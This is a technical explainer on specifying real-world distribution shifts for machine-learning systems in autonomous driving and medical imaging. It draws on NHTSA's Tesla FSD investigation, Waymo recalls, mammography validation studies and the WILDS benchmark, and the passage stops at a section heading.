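# Specifying Real-World Distribution Shifts in Autonomous Driving and Medicine

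## What a distribution shift is and what a specification must say

Developers train a machine-learning model on a finite sample of data, collected in particular places, with particular equipment and over a particular period, and then deploy it somewhere else or later. The deployment distribution is the probability distribution of inputs and outcomes for a system in service at a stated place and over a stated period. A distribution shift is a difference between the deployment distribution and the distribution of the training data. A shift specification is a written, testable statement of how the two distributions differ. Engineers need one to decide what to test before release, and safety assessors need one to judge whether those were the right tests.

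### Why a test score holds only for its own distribution

Each training example pairs an input X with an outcome Y. In driving, X might be a sweep from a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) and Y the positions and sizes of the cars in it. In a hospital, X might be a mammogram and Y a radiologist's finding. Developers usually shuffle their examples, fit the model to one part and score it on the rest. Stanford AI Lab explains that this random split goes with the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that knowing one example gives no information about the others, and "identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same distribution.

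Shuffling the data before splitting it makes the training and test sets alike, including in what the original collection left out. The test score therefore estimates the model's average performance over the distribution behind that collection. A larger test set from the same collection makes the estimate more precise, but brings it no closer to the average over a different distribution. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 70% at night. On a test set where 90% of the pedestrians appear by day, it finds 92.5% of them overall. Where half the pedestrians appear at night, the same detector finds 82.5%.

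Real drops can be far larger. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a lidar-based car detector on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear weather and daylight. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses cars or reports false ones. On nearby, unobstructed cars, the detector scored 82.5 on held-out KITTI scenes but 11.9 on the Waymo dataset from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The same kind of detector scored 85.3 on the Waymo scenes after training on Waymo data, so the American scenes were not simply harder. Most of the drop came from differences in car size. The detector had learned German sizes, and Germany's best-selling car was a four-metre compact while America's was a five-metre truck. A correction that used little more than the average car size raised the score on nearby,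 unobstructed cars by 41.4 points.

The hospital example concerns IAIA-BL, a model that classifies the edge of a breast mass as circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated (spiky). Its developers trained it on mammograms from Duke University. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested it on images from Emory University. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With only 103 Emory images, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.51 to 0.75, but it is still well below Duke's. Two other models trained on the same Duke data had similar drops. Because nobody trained a comparison model at Emory, this study, unlike Wang and colleagues' design, cannot distinguish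 the effect of the shift from the Emory cases being harder to begin with.

Newer models still lose accuracy on datasets they were not trained on. The camera-based detector in *MAGneT-3D* (Kotb, Meier and colleagues, 2026) scores 32.9% on the dataset it was trained on and averages 18.6% on three others, up from 12.1% for the earlier method it builds on. The paper traces part of the earlier method's failure to the starting positions for its object search, which training had fitted to one camera's field of view. Across the four datasets, the front cameras' fields of view range from 50 to 90 degrees. In medicine, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% lost accuracy on external data and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC.

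### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome. It factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)

P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y) how often each outcome occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the input, which a predictive model is trained to approximate. P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs for a given outcome. The standard types of shift differ in which of these distributions change and which stay fixed.

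In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the driving example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. In hospitals, the usual causes are different scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026). Such changes can affect many variables. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care datasets in pairs and found that 18 to 29 of 48 variables differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum.

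Accuracy can fall even when P(Y|X) has not changed, because a model only approximates P(Y|X), and approximates it best where training examples were plentiful. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a predictor can carry over to a new population if the training data cover the range of cases there, but that nothing guarantees its performance on kinds of variation absent from those data.

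In a label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Most steering angles in the Udacity driving dataset are near zero because most driving is straight. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) removes near-zero angles and adds sharp turns to simulate the label shift that a winding road would cause. In a hospital, the equivalent is a change in how common a disease is. Suppose a sign on a scan appears in 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. A patient with the sign has a 50% probability of having the disease if one patient in ten has it, but about 16% if one in fifty does.

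As the arithmetic shows, a label shift generally changes P(Y|X) as well as P(Y). *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines label shift with P(Y|X) fixed. This looks like a slip, since the paper's method for correcting for prevalence assumes that P(X|Y), the appearance of each class, stays fixed.

In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) lists pedestrian priority, pedestrian habits and tolerance of traffic violations among the differences between countries. A person standing at the kerb may step out in one country and wait in another, so the same image requires a different prediction. In medicine, Castro and colleagues note that two centres may grade the same scan on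 different scales. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a similar effect from treatment, where patients with the same readings may deteriorate less often at a hospital that intervenes earlier.

Definitions of concept shift vary. Abdelsamea and colleagues require only that P(Y|X) differ, which would also include most label shifts, while Ullrich and colleagues add that P(X) must stay the same. A specification should therefore state which factors are supposed to change and which should stay fixed, and not rely on the name alone. The stricter definition also explains why concept shift is hard to notice. If P(X) has not changed, incoming images alone will not reveal the shift, and someone has to collect new outcomes.

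Real shifts usually mix the three. The two hospitals in Moffett and colleagues' study differed in several ways at once:

- GE machines produced 63 of the 78 Duke test images, while every Emory image came from a Hologic machine, and the Emory patients were younger (covariate shift).
- 36 of the 78 Duke images showed malignant masses, against 27 of 103 at Emory (label shift).
- A single radiologist labelled the mass edges at Duke, whereas several did so at Emory, on a judgement about which radiologists often disagree (concept shift).

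Nobody can tell from the fall to 0.63 how much each of these contributed. The comparison between German and American cars also mixes several changes. Car size is part of what the detector must predict, and it also alters the laser returns in the input. The two datasets also used different lidars.

Researchers disagree about whether it is worth identifying the type of a shift when types can be mixed. Ullrich and colleagues think that in practice recognising a shift matters more than determining its nature, because the process that generates the data in a complex task is often unknown or unobservable. Roschewitz and colleagues disagree, at least for medical images, because a remedy for one type can do harm under another. Recalibrating a model's outputs is a simple fix when only prevalence has changed, but if the cause is a new scanner, it may badly degrade the model's calibration. Both positions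 seem right for different jobs. An alarm in a moving car only has to detect that a shift has happened, but someone writing a specification in advance has to decide what to measure, and that depends on the type: inputs for a covariate shift, the frequency of outcomes for a label shift, and newly labelled cases for a concept shift.

### The operational design domain

Driving engineers already write down conditions as an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to operate. The ISO 34501 definition, quoted in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A companion standard, ISO 34503, sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and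 dynamic elements such as other road users. Many entries are ranges or yes/no values. The paper's machine-readable version includes a rain class of 2.5 to 7.6 millimetres per hour, a lane width between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and a yes/no value for clear lane markings.

An ODD sets the boundary of the conditions a vehicle may operate in, but it normally doesn't give the frequencies needed to specify a distribution. Two taxi fleets, one in Bergen and one in Phoenix, could share an ODD that permits rain, even though it rains far more often in Bergen. Skoglund and colleagues note that their format could hold probabilities, but they leave them out of their basic version. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that ISO 34503 has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the conditions in which a vehicle is expected to operate.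 That comes closer to the deployment distribution, but a list of expected conditions still lacks frequencies. ISO 34503 does not require an ODD for a Level 5 system, which can drive anywhere, but such a system's training and deployment distributions could still differ.

An input inside the operational design domain (ODD) is not necessarily well represented in the training data. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the car's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never have learned the rare sign if only a handful of training images show it.

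A specification also needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format from the standards body ASAM. A restrictive definition excludes whatever it does not mention, and a permissive one includes it. If a document does not mention sleet, whether it allows driving in sleet depends on the mode, which a reader could easily miss.

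### From a label to a specification

Many datasets describe conditions with labels such as "foggy". The driver in a "foggy" image might have been able to see 50 metres or 800, and two datasets may define the label differently. Hodge and colleagues argue that when developers write safety requirements, they should state a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector" (OOD, or out-of-distribution, data is unlike the training data). A shift specification needs to describe the world outside the model just as precisely. The table gives two examples with invented figures.

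| Question | Instead of "foggy" | Instead of "different scanner" |
|---|---|---|
| Which variable? | Visibility in metres | Scanner model |
| Measured how? | Roadside sensor, one-minute averages | Entry in the image file's header |
| With what distribution? | In fog, median 120 m, with a tenth of minutes below 50 m | 80% model A and 20% model B in training; all model B in service |
| How often? | 4% of operating hours, against 0.2% in the training data | Every examination at the new site, about 60 a day |
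| For how long? | Half of all episodes last more than two hours | From March until the hospital next replaces its machines |
| Together with what else? | Mostly before 9 a.m., on wet roads | Younger patients and a different group of radiologists |

Every entry in the specification is useful because measurements could show it to be false, which they couldn't do for a label like "foggy". If fog is listed as 4% of operating hours, someone with a visibility sensor and a winter of records can find that it was actually 9%.

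### The order of the task

The work falls into six steps. Their order matters, mainly because each one limits what the next can find.

1. List the conditions that the system will meet in service. Each named condition that can vary, such as time of day or scanner model, is a factor. The list should come before any look at the dataset's own tags, which cover only what its makers thought of recording.
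2. Audit the data against the list. Hodge and colleagues ask whether data are complete, relevant, accurate and balanced with respect to the ODD. For medical images, Castro and colleagues begin by reconstructing how a dataset's images and annotations came about, including which patients or images the collectors left out. Public benchmarks need the same treatment, even those designed around real shifts, such as WILDS.
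3. Describe each change in numbers: the mean, the variance and the distribution type, meaning the shape of the distribution apart from those two. The description should also state which of P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) the author expects to move.
4. Combine the conditions. If fog fills 4% of operating hours and darkness 40%, the share of hours with both could be anything from zero to 4%, and only joint records can settle it.
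5. Allow for time. Successive video frames resemble one another, as do successive readings from one patient, so ten thousand frames from a single foggy morning contain much less information about fog than their number suggests.
6. Check the result against field data and revise it. Inputs are the easier part to check. Castro and colleagues warn that data from a deployed system arrive without reference annotations, so checking P(Y) or P(Y|X) means paying experts to label cases or waiting for the outcomes.

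## Listing the conditions a driving system meets in service

A list of conditions can draw on crash reports, design documents and published standards. Crash reports reveal conditions that the designers overlooked, but only after a crash. Design documents cover the conditions that the designers anticipated. A standard supplies systematic headings but is not written for a particular car or city. Two American cases from 2026, one about Tesla and one about Waymo, provide unusually detailed public material.

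### What nine Tesla crashes put on the list

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires driver supervision. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a necessary step before the agency can seek a recall. The document that opened the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and counts nine crashes, one of them fatal.

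The crashes involved glare, fog or airborne dust. In those NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA's report closing the first stage of the inquiry, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), adds a claim Tesla made on an April 2025 earnings call. Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which uses the camera sensor's raw light readings, and that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

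Neither claim removes much from the list. "May have affected" is weaker than "would have prevented", and it leaves six crashes that the update presumably would not have affected. The photon-counting claim concerns glare, so fog and dust would stay on the list even if it were correct. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated warning software or which cars had it. A specification should name the software version, because low sun may be dangerous to one car but not to another of the same model.

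Nine crashes are enough to put glare, fog and dust on the list, but they are almost no help in estimating how often cars meet these conditions or how risky each one is. Nobody has published a count of the uneventful drives through fog. The figure of 3.2 million covers vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not their drivers use it. Nine may also be an undercount, because NHTSA was analysing six more incidents and Tesla had told it that limitations in data and labelling made it impossible to identify crashes with FSD engaged uniformly. A condition that is absent from the crash reports isn't necessarily safe. If none of the nine crashes happened in sleet, sleet may be harmless or rare, or drivers may switch the system off when it starts.

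By early December 2026 the regulator had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. In July it had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the answers, including those on individual crashes and photon counting. The answers may never be made public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists. The questions are public, though, and anyone listing the conditions their own system meets can use them.

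### The regulator's letter as a model list

Most of the useful questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concern things an engineer can measure. In Request 8, NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system detects an object, the greatest distance at which it classifies one (recognises what it is), and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla has to give each figure for clear, well-lit conditions and for fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla also has to give the corresponding parameters, such as visibility range or fog density.

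If Tesla has no such figures, NHTSA accepts comparable test data. If Tesla has neither, it must describe how it expects performance to differ from the clear baseline and explain why. A shift specification could use the same order of preference and mark each entry as measured, inferred from similar tests, or expected, so that readers don't mistake a guess about smoke for a test result.

Request 7 sorts conditions by what the system does in them. Tesla has to describe the conditions in which FSD recognises the problem and stays engaged, those in which it recognises the problem and hands control to the driver, and those that it cannot recognise at all. For each condition and severity that leads to a handover, NHTSA wants these intervals:

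- from the moment the obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection of the condition until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until disengagement

The first interval matters so much because fog can leave a driver almost no time to react. Suppose a camera detects a stopped car at 200 metres in clear air and at 60 metres in fog. At 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), the driver would reach the stopped car in 6.7 seconds in clear air and 2 seconds in fog. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 56 metres. If the alert in fog comes only when the camera detects the car, the driver has 4 metres, or about an eighth of a second, to start braking, which is too little time for a person to react. To be useful, the alert has to come when the system recognises the fog, before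 the stopped car is visible.

In Request 15, NHTSA asks for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the warning software, the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in each set, and counts of correct and false warnings. The warning software is a classifier with its own training data, so a distribution shift can affect it too. Fog unlike the training examples could make the system worse at detecting cars and fog at the same time. A specification for such a system should compare service conditions with the training data for both car detection and the warning software.

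NHTSA's letter to Tesla has gaps that a specification shouldn't copy. Airborne dust appears only in the request about training data, and smoke only in the request about detection distances. Neither request mentions snow or road spray. More importantly, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. Even complete answers would show how many foggy examples Tesla trained on, but not how much its customers drive in fog. Someone adapting the letter should use one set of conditions throughout and ask for the hours or miles driven in each.

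In the letter, NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Internal design documents like this are a better source for a list of conditions than public statements. The statements that Tesla has to confirm or correct include Elon Musk's post that FSD "can operate in all conditions", a reply to someone who had said that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. If a developer acknowledges no limits, the list has to include every condition that the roads and climate can produce.

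### Conditions that a car perceives and handles wrongly

Waymo operates driverless taxis that use cameras, radar and lidar. On April 20, 2026, an empty one reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this defect. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

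The Tesla crashes were failures of perception, whereas this car detected the hazard and responded wrongly. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it detects flood water, and more pictures of floods in the training data might not have changed its behaviour. Each entry on the list therefore needs a required response next to the condition, such as "stops before water deeper than 15 centimetres". Investigators need the right records to tell the two failures apart after an incident. NHTSA asked Tesla for annotated and raw video and for renderings of the planned path with the relevant road users in view. If the hazard appears in the car's representation of the scene and the planned path still runs through it, the fault lies in the planning.

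The flood case may not have involved a distribution shift. The field for the cause of the defect on the NHTSA form is blank. Floods may have been rare in Waymo's training data, or the car may have followed a bad rule that would have failed even if floods had been common in the data. Flooding belongs on the list either way, because the cars meet it in service.

Freeway construction zones produced both kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway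 hazards, or both. By June 29, all its vehicles capable of driverless operation had new software meant to improve recognition, correct the priorities and slow the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that on November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. Despite earlier corrections, three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were attempting to block Interstate 280. Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. To resume freeway driving in California, it must provide evidence that its cars can detect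 and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

These incidents suggest that "construction zone" is too coarse an entry. A ramp closed by a sign, a lane closed by cones and a freeway closed by moving police cars look different, and a car could handle one correctly and fail on another. They also differ in how much warning the operator gets. Waymo can put a planned closure on its maps the day before, but police can set up a blockade within minutes. The list should record how a closure is marked, whether the operator knew of it beforehand, and whether people are working there.

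On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still developing the final remedy when it reported to NHTSA in May. In November it suspended its Bay Area service twice. It did so on November 18 because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The second suspension began at 4 a.m. on November 23, ahead of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026).

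Such rules change the deployment distribution. If the cars stay parked during storms, the worst hours of the winter largely drop out of it, and a city's weather records will overstate the flooding that the cars meet. But some exposure remains. A suspension that starts once streets are flooding comes too late for cars already on the road, and a pause based on a forecast fails when the forecast is wrong. So a specification should state the suspension rule and keep flooding on the list, with a frequency for what gets past the rule. (A storm also reaches every car in a city at once, which complicates any count of observations.)

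### Choosing a taxonomy

The ISO 34503 headings (scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements) are a sensible default for listing conditions. They describe the world rather than a particular car, so two manufacturers can use them for the same street. Going through them one by one also identifies conditions that have not yet shown up in a crash.

However, a hazard often falls under more than one heading. Rain is an environmental condition, but the dip in the road where it collects is scenery. Glare requires a low sun and a road that points towards it. The police cars in a rolling blockade are dynamic elements, although they close the road. A practical solution is to file each hazard under whatever the car has to respond to, such as water on the lane, and to record the causes as separate, linked factors. Otherwise one team will list floods under weather, another will list them under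 roads, and a third will leave them out on the assumption that another team has covered them.

In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA defines reduced visibility by its effect. The term covers circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, "that the vehicle cannot clear" and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The definition suits a defect investigation because it includes anything that blinds the cameras, even if nobody anticipated it. It is less suitable for describing a distribution. If better exposure control lets the cameras cope with a low sun, the low sun no longer counts as reduced visibility. Shares of driving time in reduced visibility would then not be comparable between software versions or manufacturers. The definition would also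 miss the flood, because Waymo's car detected it. It seems better to name factors by the state of the world and measure the loss of detection distance under each one.

The remaining question is how finely to divide a factor. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) divides "snow" into conditions in the air (from a light dusting to a complete whiteout), conditions on the road surface (such as snow cover or icy patches), and snow piled along the roadside. Waymo's software also distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. The division is useful because the parts vary separately. On the morning after a storm, the air may be clear while the road is icy and the snowbanks are at their highest. A dataset that labels only falling snow as "snow" would count that morning as good weather. The parts also affect the car differently, since a whiteout limits what it can see and ice limits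 how quickly it can stop.

Finer categories leave less data in each. Waymo reports tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions. If the total were 50,000 and the list had three levels of snowfall, four road surfaces, and roadsides with or without snowbanks, the 24 combinations would average about 2,100 miles each. Rare ones, such as a whiteout on ice, would have far fewer. A category is worth splitting if the parts can change independently, the car should act differently in each, and someone can tell them apart in the records.

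### A measured quantity or a category

Visibility, water depth and snowfall vary by degree, so the list should record them as numbers. A reader can convert a visibility of 700 metres to "fog" or "no fog" using any threshold, but can't recover the measurement from the label. Categories suit differences of kind, such as slush and ice, or cones and police cars. Many factors need both a number and a category. For an obscured view, the list should record the visibility in metres and the substance in the air, since fog and dust may affect a sensor differently at the same visibility.

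The quantity should be as close as possible to what the car has to deal with. Rainfall is easy to obtain, but it is a poor measure of flooding. The forecast behind ABC News' report included coastal flooding from king tides, the highest tides of the year, and a tide can flood a street on a dry day. Water depth on the lane covers both causes. In its flood recall report to NHTSA, Waymo gives no depth at which a lane becomes "untraversable" and no speed at which a road counts as "higher speed", apart from the 40 mph limit where the incident took place. A tester could not tell whether 10 centimetres of water on a 35 mph street is included.

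Glare needs a separate variable from visibility, because a driver facing the sun may have many kilometres of visibility in the meteorological sense. The angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight is a reasonable choice. It is easy to calculate from the time, position and direction of travel, even for old recordings that nobody labelled for glare. Cloud, tall buildings and a dirty windscreen change the effect, so the angle indicates when glare is possible but not how strong it is.

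A first version of the list for a fleet of driverless taxis might look like this:

| Factor | What to record | Required response | Reason for listing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, smoke or airborne dust | Substance; visibility in metres | Slow down until the car can stop within its detection distance | Tesla crashes; smoke from the NHTSA letter |
| Glare | Angle between sun and camera; cloud cover | Same as for fog | Tesla crashes |
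| Water on the lane | Depth in centimetres; speed limit | Stop before water above a stated depth | Waymo flood recall |
| Winter road surface | Normal, snow, slush or ice; measured grip | Brake earlier and more gently | Waymo's winter categories |
| Closed lane, ramp or road | Signs, cones or vehicles; known in advance or not; workers present or not | Stay out, or leave safely | Waymo construction recall; California order |
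| Anything else | Sensor recording, time and place | Slow down or stop, and ask for remote help | Conditions nobody has named |

### Conditions nobody has named

A restrictive operational design domain handles the last row by excluding every condition it does not mention. This works only if the car, or someone supervising it, detects that conditions are no longer on the list. The software in the Tesla crashes failed to do so in conditions as familiar as glare and fog. NHTSA asks Tesla to describe the reduced visibility conditions that its system cannot recognise, but Tesla can describe only those that its engineers have already discovered.

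Measuring effects is more useful here than naming causes. An operator can track the distance at which its cars first detect other vehicles and save the recording whenever that distance falls by, say, half, whatever the reason. This would pick up an unfamiliar kind of haze, but not a hazard like the flood, which the car detects well and handles badly. To find hazards of that kind, the operator can collect the occasions when a person had to intervene or a car requested remote help or braked unusually hard, and have reviewers assign each one to a factor on the list or to "anything else".

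A large fleet will meet rare conditions sooner than a small one, but it has to record and identify them before anyone can list them. Tesla has argued publicly that its fleet is large enough to deal with rare conditions. One post that NHTSA quotes says the fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. But Tesla told the regulator that it could not uniformly identify even its crashes. Waymo uses simulation to prepare for events such as the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans, but somebody has to think of an event before simulating it.

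The reviewers' records also allow a rough estimate of how much is still missing, using the Good–Turing estimator, which ecologists use for unseen species. If reviewers have sorted n events into kinds, and f of those kinds have occurred exactly once, the probability that the next event will be of a new kind is about f/n. With 200 events and 12 kinds seen once, that probability is about 6%.

The formula assumes independent events from an unchanging distribution, and fleet data often violate both assumptions. If seven cars drive into the same closure on one day, the reviewers should count one event. Counting seven would make a newly discovered problem look familiar and lower the estimate. The count must also restart when the fleet moves to a city with a different climate. A type of event that keeps turning up under "anything else" should get its own name, measurement and row.

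## Checking which shifts a benchmark contains

An engineer with a list of conditions can check which of them a dataset covers. Public robustness benchmarks contain a benchmark shift, a difference between training and test data that the makers designed or that arose from how they collected the data. A good score under that shift is evidence about performance on the road or in a hospital only to the extent that the shift resembles the one the system meets in use. The resemblance is often poor, for a few recurring reasons.

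### How conditions go missing

Many robustness tests artificially degrade ordinary recordings. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 kinds of camera degradation, each at five strengths, to ten clips of real driving. The resulting 600 clips contain only the streets and traffic in the original ten, so they add no new types of junction.

"Fog, strength 3" can be compared with a visibility sensor's records only if the benchmark's makers have worked out what strength 3 means in metres. Fixed strengths can also miss the point where a detector fails, since it may work at one strength and fail well before the next. These tests usually apply one corruption at a time, so they leave out other conditions that come with fog, such as a wet road.

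Real recordings have gaps too, because people choose when and where to record. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded real bad weather for *S2R-Bench*, partly because simulated snow leaves out ice on the sensors and cars buried under snow. They drove about 700 kilometres in and around Beijing between December 13, 2023 and January 18, 2024. The conditions they list don't include rain, which is rare in Beijing in midwinter. Their 1,604 frames of fog amount to roughly 24 sequences of 20 seconds, which could all have been recorded on a single day.

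Benchmark makers also decide how often each condition occurs. ACDC, a set of real driving images in bad conditions, is split evenly between fog, night, rain and snow, according to Sun, Segu and colleagues in *SHIFT*. Equal shares make it easier to compare conditions, but no city has these conditions in equal proportions. This gap is the easiest to repair, because if the makers publish the accuracy for each condition, a reader can weight the figures by how often each condition is expected in service. Weighting can't make up for a condition that has no data, and it is only approximate for scores such as average precision, which depend on the whole test set at once.

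*Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) argues that distribution shift is a symptom of "context shift", a meaningful change in how people create, collect and curate data. Groh's questions about a dataset include who appears in it, who annotated it, when and where it was collected, and what incentives shaped it. In dermatology, for example, models trained on images of only light or only dark skin were more accurate on skin tones close to those in their training images. Asking who appears in the data would reveal the missing skin tones before anyone trained a model.

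Such questions can identify possible shifts, but they don't measure their effects and can miss the shift that lowers accuracy. Groh describes researchers who rebuilt the test sets of the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy still fell by 3% to 15%, apparently because of subtle, unintended changes in the data.

### WILDS and the driving dataset it left out

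Around 2020, researchers often tested robustness on artificial shifts such as recoloured digits or photographs with added noise. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts from real applications, none of which involves driving. Five of the tasks were to identify animals in camera-trap photographs, tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, genetic changes in images of cells, wheat heads in field images, and toxic online comments. The other five were to predict the biological activity of molecules, land use from satellite images, wealth from satellite images, the star ratings of product reviews, and the next piece of a computer program.

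Each dataset consists of domains, such as hospitals or cameras. If P_d is the distribution of the data from domain d, the training and test distributions are mixtures of the same ingredients with different weights q:

P_train = Σ_d q_d(train) P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_d(test) P_d

Testing on a new hospital is domain generalization, in which the test domains have zero weight in training. In a subpopulation shift, the training data include every test domain, but in different proportions. The weights correspond to the "how often" entry in a shift specification. Because the formula treats each domain's distribution P_d as fixed, a hospital that replaces its scanners halfway through the study has to count as two domains.

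A dataset had to meet three criteria to enter WILDS. Models had to do substantially worse on the test data than on data like their training data. Experts in the field had to judge that the split and the performance measure reflected a real use. The problem also had to be solvable in principle, so the training data had to span several domains, with a label identifying each one.

Requiring a performance drop makes sense for developing training methods, because a method can't close a gap that isn't there. But it makes the ten datasets a biased sample of real shifts. Anyone who looked only at them would conclude that a change of hospital, camera or country always lowers performance.

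BDD100K, a collection of driving images from tens of thousands of drivers, did not meet this requirement. Koh and colleagues trained models to decide whether each of nine kinds of object, such as bicycles, traffic lights and trucks, appeared in an image. To test a shift in time of day, they trained on 64,993 images, roughly half of them from daytime, and tested on 4,742 images from other times of day. Accuracy was 87.1% on held-out images with the same mix of times as the training set and 89.7% on the non-daytime images. To test a shift in location, they trained models on New York images, which were 87.9% accurate on held-out New York images and 86.9% accurate on images from California.

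They attribute this to the task being too easy, since noticing a pair of tail lights at night is easier than drawing an accurate box around the car. Later results fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues trained models on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them in the dataset's other conditions. A detector's average precision fell from 31.8 to 26.5. A segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or car, fell from 46.0 to 37.4 in mIoU, which measures overlap with the correct regions on a scale from 0 to 100.

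The design of the time-of-day test probably mattered as well. About half of the training images, some 32,000, were non-daytime, compared with all of the test images, so the test does not show how a model trained only on daytime images would do at night. Accuracy on yes/no questions can also rise without any improvement in recognition. If bicycles appear in 10% of images by day and 3% at night, a model that always answers "no bicycle" is 90% accurate by day and 97% accurate at night.

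Nobody trained a comparison model on non-daytime images alone, either. Koh and colleagues show how much this can matter with another dataset they left out, in which models predict where a protein binds to DNA in different types of cell. For one protein, models scored 68.3 on the cell types they had trained on and 45.0 on liver cells. But models trained on liver cells reached only 57.6, so nearly half of the 23.3-point gap probably came from the liver data being harder. In BDD100K, the test images could instead have been easier, which would have hidden a loss caused by the shift.

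The BDD100K result therefore supports only the claim that models trained on that mixture of images could still tell fairly well which objects were present after dark and in California. It does not show that New York and California look alike, so a specification should keep its entries for location and time of day, and state which task any reassuring test used.

### Recorded, simulated and corrupted driving data

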